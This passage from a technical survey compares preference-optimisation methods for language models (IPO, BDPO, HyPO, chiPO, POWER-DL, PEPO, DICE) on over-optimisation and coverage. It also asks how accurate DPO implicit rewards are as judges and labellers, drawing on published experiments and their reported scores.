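At $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO loss on a pair with a single label reaches its minimum when the odds have shifted 148-fold. If the labels conflict and a share $p$ of them favour $y_1$, the best log-ratio is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. In the example, where $y_1$ wins 55.5% of the time, IPO would raise the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ only 1.7-fold, compared with ninefold for DPO.

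*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says this boundedness resolves DPO's over-optimisation. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But the bound applies to the objective, and the loss still depends only on the two compared responses. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.1 and giving the rest to $y_3$ leaves IPO's loss unchanged. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can end with an infinite KL divergence when global coverage fails, even if it exactly minimises its loss averaged over the data distribution. The penalty for overshooting may still help in practice, as in the Pythia runs, by limiting the side effects of training on shared weights.

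*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed margin can leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. IPO's target is the reference model's log-ratio plus $1/(2\tau)$. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, the 148-fold shift still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. A small enough $\tau$ would reverse the order, but it would also shift every other pair by the same amount.

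Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking DPO*, limits what training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In DPO's loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so once the rejected response is rare, the loss can fall much further only if the preferred response becomes more likely.

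This also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. Training starts at the reference, where $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. If the loss on the pair never rises, the ratio never falls, so $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response can lose at most half its probability. This is a tight limit for a long response, which without it can become thousands of times less likely even as the model improves. But the proof covers only one pair. With many pairs and shared weights, the total loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

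Cho and colleagues tested the mechanism by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The log of the total probability of the preferred and rejected responses declined steadily under DPO and stayed high under BDPO, and they conclude that DPO moves probability to responses outside the data. This evidence is indirect because the measurement doesn't show which responses gained probability. A model also gives any particular long response almost no probability already, so a further fall frees very little for other responses. The conclusion therefore depends on similar responses losing probability too, which Cho and colleagues consider likely.

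On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the 0.5B model scored 27.2 after BDPO and 25.3 after DPO, while a 7B model scored 74.3 and 72.7. On grade-school mathematics, the 0.5B model solved 30.0% of problems after BDPO and 27.5% after DPO. Each result comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 instructions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

A common alternative adds an imitation term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to DPO's loss. Cho and colleagues object that at the usual settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, this term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as the preference term does. In their Qwen run, the preferred responses approached a probability of 100%. They also prove that BDPO's loss on a single pair is lowest when the preferred response has all the probability, but BDPO's push weakens as the margin grows, while the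 imitation term's weight stays constant. Both methods limit the probability of uncovered responses by favouring the labelled answer, even over better answers that nobody labelled.

### A KL penalty on fresh samples

HyPO, from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

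At each step, the current policy writes responses to prompts from the dataset. The extra term then lowers the log-probability of each sample in proportion to $\log \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The samples need no labels, because the penalty uses only the probabilities from the two models. If $y_3$ has risen to 90%, most samples will be $y_3$, with a log-ratio of 4.5, and the penalty lowers its probability.

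If optimisation is exact, even a very small $\lambda$ determines the policy in the example. Of all the policies that keep $y_1$ nine times as likely as $y_2$, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives $y_3$ a probability of 1.4%. Its implicit reward for $y_3$ is the average of those for $y_1$ and $y_2$, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. The KL penalty therefore gives an uncovered response an average implicit reward, which is a moderate assumption but not a cautious one.

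Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, with three runs per setting. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

At 1.4B, the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 points for each method, so the larger model gives the clearer result. The explicit reward model's average score for the 2.8B summaries hardly changed, from 2.43 to 2.51. HyPO's divergence stayed below DPO's over five epochs. In a chat experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO.

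HyPO generates text during training, which ordinary DPO avoids, but it needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO uses. Its win rates on summarisation were below published PPO results. In theory, a policy kept within a set KL divergence of the reference policy has the same local-coverage guarantee as reinforcement learning, though that guarantee can be weak.

TR-DPO, which moves the reference during training, relaxes the constraint instead. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) suggest that the loss surface becomes nearly flat once DPO's margins are large, so training cannot easily reverse a fall in the probability of preferred responses. Resetting the reference returns the margins to zero. They repeated Rafailov and colleagues' tree experiment 100 times and found that TR-DPO left less probability on paths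 outside the data. With a Llama-3-8B base model, periodic resets raised the AlpacaEval score from 18.2 to 27.7.

Occasionally resetting the reference can help optimisation, but frequent resets let the policy drift too far. On TL;DR with a 2.8B model, replacing the reference every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with DPO and lost 42%. Replacing it every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%. This dependence on update frequency may explain why the benefit of resets seems to conflict with the result that a moving reference compounds errors.

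### Pessimism and coverage of one good policy

*Pessimism* treats a poorly supported response as worse than its estimated reward. Its main advantage is a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy. Researchers measure this coverage with

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

assuming that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. The 1% policy has $C^\pi = 1.6$, while a policy that always writes $y_3$ has $C^\pi = 100$. If $y_3$ had a reference probability of one in a billion, the second figure would be a billion, but the first would hardly change.

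Without pessimism, a learner might mistake any policy for the best one, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst-covered policy. With pessimism, poorly covered policies receive low estimates, and the number of labels needed to compete with a good policy depends on that policy's own $C^\pi$. This guarantee is stronger because it holds under a much weaker condition. It also applies to every comparison policy at once, including the reference policy, for which $C^\pi = 1$, so with enough data, training should never end much below its starting point. However, training isn't guaranteed to find the best response if the data doesn't cover it.

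Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain this guarantee by penalising the $\chi^2$-divergence, which here equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$. The reason this works is short. Suppose a learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference's responses. Its average absolute error on the policy's responses is then at most

$$\sqrt{C^\pi \varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2} C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

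Subtracting $\beta C^\pi/2$ from the estimated reward therefore gives a value that exceeds the true reward by at most $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$, however far the policy has moved. The KL divergence grows too slowly to guarantee this bound. For the 90% policy, the KL divergence is 3.9 and the $\chi^2$-divergence is 40, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.39 and 4.0.

$\chi$PO combines the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences and changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's implicit reward $\beta \log z$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta(z + \log z)$ and clips the resulting margins. If true rewards span a range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under this penalty can raise a response's probability at most about ninefold, compared with 22,000-fold under KL alone.

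The new loss still involves only compared pairs, so a policy that writes $y_3$ 90% of the time can still fit the labels. But that policy now implies that the reward for $y_3$ is 9.6 higher than the reward for $y_1$, and that people would prefer $y_3$ almost every time instead of 65% of the time. A plausible limit on rewards rules this out, and so would a few comparisons.

$\chi$PO's guarantee requires the preference data to come from the reference policy, but in many public datasets it does not. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* adds that getting the best rate requires knowing the good policy's $C^\pi$ in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for general preferences that no reward explains, such as cyclic ones.

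### Distilling a reward model, or several

Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model but keep DPO's simple training. They first fit a reward model $r$ to the preferences, then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the model's:

$$\big(\hat\Delta - \Delta\big)^2, \qquad \hat\Delta = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores that $r$ gives the same two responses. Every pair now has a finite target, even if it has only one label. The pairs need no labels, so the developer can include responses that were missing from the preference data. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs are diverse enough, the policy that minimises the loss is the one reinforcement learning on $r$ would reach. Unlike DPO, this loss constrains uncompared responses relative to compared ones, but it relies on the reward model's estimates to do so,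 and if $r$ overrates $y_3$, the policy learns to overrate it too.

Their pessimistic version uses a family of reward models that all fit the preferences reasonably well and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. They show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the distillation loss. Song and colleagues note that this term uses samples from the reference, whereas HyPO's uses samples from the policy. In the example, among policies that fit the labels, the KL term selects the one that leaves $y_3$ at exactly 1%.

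Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially in its pessimistic version. Distillation requires a reward model, although the developer can score all the responses once before training starts.

Penalising divergence on the reference's samples is closely related to adding an imitation term to DPO, which other researchers have also justified as pessimism. Huang and colleagues prove that this approach can fail to achieve a single-policy guarantee unless the set of policies is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Sets of neural network policies are generally not convex. The exploration bonus in XPO is like the imitation term but with the opposite sign.

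### Lucky and unlucky labels

A response that appears only once in the data can cause similar trouble to one that never appears, because its single label may be wrong by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two cases in *Sail into the Headwind*. In Type I reward hacking, a bad response wins its only comparison and training promotes it. With a reward gap of 1, the bad response wins 27% of the time. In Type II, a good response loses its only comparison, and training suppresses it even though the model already wrote it often.

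They construct a Type I problem with three responses in which DPO, IPO and $\chi$PO each have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in true reward, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\chi$PO, the result requires $\beta \le 1/3$. This result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, because the data in this problem do not come from the initial policy. All three methods, and DPO with an imitation term, also fail on a similar Type II problem.

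Their first remedy, POWER, drops the reference policy. In its place, it rewards *weighted entropy*, $-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log \pi(y)$, and assumes the least favourable reward that still fits the labels reasonably well. With weights of $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of a response, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\tfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \tfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \tfrac{1}{|y_w|} - \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big) + \eta\beta\,\tfrac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}.$$

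The last term rewards imitation of preferred responses, so many reliable labels can outweigh one lucky win. POWER has a single-policy guarantee and solves the Type I problem. Dropping the reference model also avoids penalising a good, well-covered response just because the initial model seldom wrote it. But POWER still fails on the Type II problem, losing more than 0.2.

The full method, POWER-DL, adds *dynamic labels*. Each pair starts with its recorded label, which then drifts towards the preference the policy currently predicts. In the analysis, the policy learns the labels of common pairs before the drift matters, while rare pairs stop affecting it early and leave its initial preference nearly unchanged. The language-model experiments had no repeated comparisons to count, so the method used each pair's single label as its win rate. It is therefore unclear whether the labels drifted most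 on poorly covered pairs.

Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models on one dataset of about 7,000 pairs and another of about 61,000. In one setting, the responses came from existing datasets, while in the other, the initial model wrote them and a reward model picked the best and worst. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | 7,000 pairs, existing responses | 7,000 pairs, own responses | 61,000 pairs, existing responses | 61,000 pairs, own responses |
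|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| $\chi$PO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

$\chi$PO did much worse than DPO on existing responses and slightly better on the model's own, as its assumption about the data would suggest. Like POWER, SimPO normalises by length and has no reference policy, but it lacks POWER's imitation term. SimPO still beat DPO in three of the four settings, so pessimism explains only part of POWER's advantage over DPO. POWER-DL also beat DPO in all four settings with Mistral-7B.

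Rashidinejad and Tian chose each method's settings by how well the trained model ranked held-out pairs. In the Pythia runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to quality, so some baselines may have had poor settings, perhaps including IPO on the larger dataset. The evidence that POWER-DL preserves other abilities is also uncertain. When trained on 61,000 existing pairs, POWER-DL has the same reported scores as another method, ROPO, on all eight further benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. The largest reported gain in mathematics is among those scores.

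For a three-round test, they split the prompts of the larger dataset into three parts. Each round used new responses scored by the reward model. The table gives the AlpacaEval score first, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 / 31.6 | 42.2 / 37.8 | 42.4 / 38.8 |
| XPO | 41.0 / 32.6 | 41.3 / 36.3 | 42.4 / 35.7 |
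| SimPO | 38.9 / 28.7 | 41.2 / 28.9 | 42.0 / 32.6 |
| POWER-DL | 41.4 / 34.4 | 43.5 / 39.8 | 46.6 / 42.1 |

DPO's AlpacaEval score nearly stopped rising after round two, while POWER-DL gained another three points. The new loss and the new labels therefore seem to help together, although three points is within the variation that Xie and colleagues attribute to the random seed. One round on all the prompts gave higher AlpacaEval scores (44.2 for DPO and 49.0 for POWER-DL) than three rounds on a third of the prompts each. On Arena-Hard, one round and three rounds scored about the same. Sampling new responses between rounds therefore had no clear benefit over using all the prompts at once.

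### Agreement between separately trained policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes PEPO, which estimates uncertainty from disagreement among policies. PEPO trains $L$ policies $\pi^\ell$, each on a separate subset of the preference data, using small adapters on a shared base model. A shift in the DPO loss makes each policy more conservative. If a response wins eight comparisons out of ten, DPO fits a win rate of 80%, while PEPO's theoretical version fits 8 out of 12, or 67%.

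The output policy then takes the lowest value that any member gives each response:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_\ell\, \pi^\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The offset $\zeta^\ell$ is the member's average log-ratio on responses from the other subsets, and subtracting it puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale. Suppose one member is the 90% policy and the other is the 1% policy. After the subtraction, their rewards are equal for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and differ only for $y_3$. Taking the minimum keeps the lower reward, so the output is the 1% policy. The minimum would not have helped if both members had overrated $y_3$, and members that start from the same base model may well share such errors.

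PEPO's single-policy guarantee does not require knowing which policy generated the data. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which contains responses from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities the developer cannot compute. But the proof treats every response as a separate object, and the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. The theorem also requires 19 ensemble members for 95% confidence with one prompt and three responses, although two or three members worked well in the experiments.

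In the UltraFeedback tests where DPO's win rate rose and then fell, PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best epoch, PEPO with Llama-3-8B won 76.1% of comparisons against the initial model, compared with 70.7% for $\chi$PO and 69.7% for DPO with imitation. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding more ensemble members eventually made some models worse, because each member was trained on less data.

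PEPO's main drawback is the extra computation it needs to generate responses. To sample exactly from $\pi_{\mathrm{out}}$, it draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it rejects many drafts when the members disagree. The main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token, but the theorem does not cover this approximation. PEPO also produces no single set of weights for further training, so it suits the end of a pipeline better than the middle of iterative DPO, unless the developer trains another model to imitate its output.

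### Missed improvements and displaced biases

Pessimism can suppress responses that would improve a model. In Song and colleagues' two-feature example, the best response, which DPO found, lay outside the data. A method that penalises everything outside the data would have suppressed it along with any bad responses there. How much this matters depends on whether the model generalises well and whether more labels will follow. Testing a doubtful response may be worth a temporary loss of quality if more labels are coming, but if the model is about to go into use, any error would reach its users.

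Another objection is that correcting one known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can increase another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor factual accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift. One plausible reason is that removing hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

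Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot detect this, even if the tester knows the true rewards. A successful correction, a displaced bias and an overcorrection can all receive the same scores on that set and differ only on the responses that the trained policy later generates. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to establish that it had succeeded.

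The experiment used an explicit reward model, but the theory also covers implicit rewards. It applies most directly to changes such as length normalisation, and less directly to a general KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses.

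## Tests of the implicit reward as a judge and as a labeller

Changing the loss adds no new labels. The easiest way to get them is to label responses with the policy's own implicit reward. Whether these labels help depends on how well the implicit reward ranks responses outside its training data. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy (50% for random guessing), which is the share of test pairs in which the response the labeller preferred has the higher reward.

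### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained from the same language models on the same preferences. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three datasets. They then tested the rewards on unused pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets of chat, web-based answers and summaries. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

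| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the implicit reward was about 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Both lost far more than 3 points of accuracy when the dataset changed, with explicit models falling by about 10 points and implicit rewards by about 13. An explicit reward model is therefore better at judging unfamiliar responses, but still not good at it.

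These datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the responses and in who labelled them. To separate the effects of these differences, Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. The first changed the prompts by training the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. The second kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used responses from Llama-3-8B, both before and after iterative DPO. The explicit model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to repeated labelling, where the responses change every round, although Gemma scored another model's responses instead of its own.

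### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap. They ask how one training step on a pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To simplify the algebra, they hold the network's internal states fixed and train only its last layer.

An explicit reward model multiplies the internal state after the whole response, $h_{x,y}$, by a vector of weights. One step changes its reward by

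$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its internal state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Internal states largely reflect meaning, so a response can gain reward without sharing a single word with the preferred one.

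For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,j} \rho_{kj}(y_w) \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{w,<j}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,j} \rho_{kj}(y_l) \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{l,<j}} \big\rangle \Big].$$

This compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $j$ in the trained ones, using the internal states just before those tokens. The coefficient $\rho$ brings in the tokens themselves. For a trained response $v$,

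$$\rho_{kj}(v) = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<j}),$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, and the preferred response is "Yes". The last term is then $0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42$. For "Yes", $\rho$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42$, so its reward goes up. For "Sure", $\rho$ is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48$, so its reward goes down. This happens because "Sure" was a likely alternative to "Yes" at the same position, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

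Razin and colleagues prove a sharper result for one-token responses. Training on "Yes" over "No" changes the last layer's weights only for those two tokens. As in the earlier case of a separate logit for each response, the implicit rewards of unseen tokens such as "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stay tied under DPO. Accuracy on tokens outside the training data is exactly 50%, counting a tie as half. An explicit reward model avoids this limit because it scores the hidden state after the answer, which may be similar for "Sure" and "Yes". With enough training, it correctly orders every new pair that the widest-margin boundary between the training states orders correctly.

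Razin and colleagues then tested the idea by training all the weights. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Four small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned these preferences perfectly under both kinds of reward. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

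An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, because it means the implicit reward was almost always higher for disagreement. The one-token theorem implies ties, so the reversal must come from the negative coefficients in the longer update equation. This is an extreme case, though, with only eight training responses, and ordinary preference data contain far more varied wording.

### Rewording compared with a change of subject

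Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets. They tested the chat models on reworded UltraFeedback responses and on two new domains, mathematics and code. GPT-4.1 reworded the responses by paraphrasing them or translating them into French and Spanish, which keeps the content but changes the tokens. For models trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, other mathematics problems took the place of the reworded responses, and the new domains were chat and code.

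| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

They conclude that implicit rewards do worse when the wording changes but as well or better when the domain changes. The evidence for the claim about domain changes is weaker than the summary suggests. The two judges in the last row nearly tie, but both are close to guessing, so the chat-trained models are the only real case of an advantage.

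The result in that case also conflicts with one from Lin and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2B models on UltraFeedback and tested them on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark, which also consists of mathematics and code. The explicit model was right 83% of the time and the implicit reward 72%. The implicit figure is the same in both studies, but the explicit figure differs by 21 points. Part of the difference may come from RewardMATH, which Razin and colleagues included in their average. The training data also matters, because when Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward scored higher on reasoning, 74% to 62%.

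The two studies also disagree about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found a gap of under 2 points on UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues found one of nearly 11. Razin and colleagues explain theirs by noting that a new response from the same dataset is more like a rewording than a new subject, but that doesn't explain why Lin and colleagues found such a small gap. The models and training settings differed, and Lin and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs for accuracy on UltraFeedback.

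Another proposed explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because its policy must learn to write good responses while an explicit model only has to recognise them. Lin and colleagues mention this idea and attribute it to Dong and colleagues. Razin and colleagues reject it with a short proof. They show that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without the policy raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ over the reference model. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy could score every correct answer above every wrong one and still find a correct answer only once in 45 million attempts.

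The proof shows that such a policy exists, and an experiment with Pythia-1B shows that training can produce one. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but its policy never generated a valid route. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty in generating may still explain why DPO policies sometimes perform worse than those trained with reinforcement learning, but it does not explain why the implicit reward is a worse judge.

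### Judging the policy's own responses

Neither study tests the implicit reward on responses that training has made likely, which are the ones that matter for over-optimisation. Self-labelling depends on an implicit reward's accuracy on samples from its own policy.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested the implicit reward of Zephyr-7B, a Mistral model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On 500 pairs of the model's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's labels 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same preferences agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on about nine times as many agreed 65.6% of the time.

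The choice of pairs favoured the implicit reward in this test, so the result does not clearly reverse the earlier findings. Chen and colleagues drew the pairs from a training set in which each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, according to the implicit reward with a length penalty. The implicit reward was therefore tested on pairs with the widest gaps in its own scores, while the explicit models' scores played no part in the selection. A fairer test would use each judge's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The next round of training used pairs selected by the implicit reward in this way, so the 70% figure still implies that about three in ten of its labels were wrong by GPT-4o's standard.

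### Labels from a frozen implicit reward

Lin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward as labellers. They first trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 5.9% to 10.1%. In each of two further rounds, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, the labeller picked the best and worst, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

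| Labeller | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Labelling with the explicit reward model added nearly four points and labelling with the implicit reward added one, with nearly all of each gain coming in the first round. Both labellers stayed frozen after the first DPO run, so the implicit reward always came from an old copy of the policy. The experiment therefore compares two fixed labellers of different accuracy. It doesn't test self-labelling with an implicit reward that changes along with the policy, or show what retraining the explicit model would have added.

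### Labels from the latest policy

Chen and colleagues do update the labeller. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already had one round of DPO on outside labels. In each further round, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a preference pair. In round $t$ the score is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

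where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters. DPO then trains the policy with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the reference.

Both references move each round, so each score measures only what the latest round changed. That change came from the original preference labels in round one and mostly from the policy's own labels in round two. The labels in round three are a further step removed from any outside judgement. With exact training and labels sampled from predicted win rates, each round in this arrangement would repeat the last one. DICE instead uses hard labels and stops each round after 300 training steps, so how much the policy changes in each round depends on the training settings.

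DICE has two safeguards. The first is a length penalty $\alpha$, set so that winners and losers are equally long on average. Without it, the winners in the Zephyr run were 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The second, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay, mixes original UltraFeedback pairs into every batch. These pairs make up half of the data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3-8B.

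The main comparison is with the method that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* introduced earlier in 2024. Yuan, Pang and colleagues prompt the model to grade its own responses instead of scoring them by probability ratio. The prompt awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance and completeness. These grades can draw on what the model learned about good answers in pretraining, which a ratio between two policies may not reflect. They are also coarse, so two good responses often tie. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to grade, but Chen and colleagues skipped this step when they used the same prompt as a baseline. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

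| Policy | Source of the pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Graded by prompt | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original pairs, moving reference | 12.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Graded by prompt | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original pairs, moving reference | 18.2 | 22.3 | 22.5 | – |

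DICE gained eight or nine points in two rounds and then lost most of that in the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop. The Llama-3 model that was prompted to grade responses also fell by five points in the third round, so the probability ratio alone doesn't explain the drop. The early gains don't appear to come just from tuning to AlpacaEval, because both policies also improved on Arena-Hard, and the same settings worked best on each benchmark.

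DICE's first-round gain with Zephyr seems to depend on outside knowledge, although Chen and colleagues say the method uses no external feedback. Self-labelling without replay or the length penalty raised the score from 12.7 to only 13.3. Adding replay alone brought it to 15.9, the length penalty alone to 18.9, and both together to 19.0. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain, and it comes from the developer's knowledge that longer responses are not necessarily better.

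This also removes most of the apparent conflict with Lin and colleagues, who used no length penalty for their implicit labeller. Their first-round gain of 0.9 points is close to the 0.6 points that Chen and colleagues got from the raw implicit reward.

### Filtering the original labels

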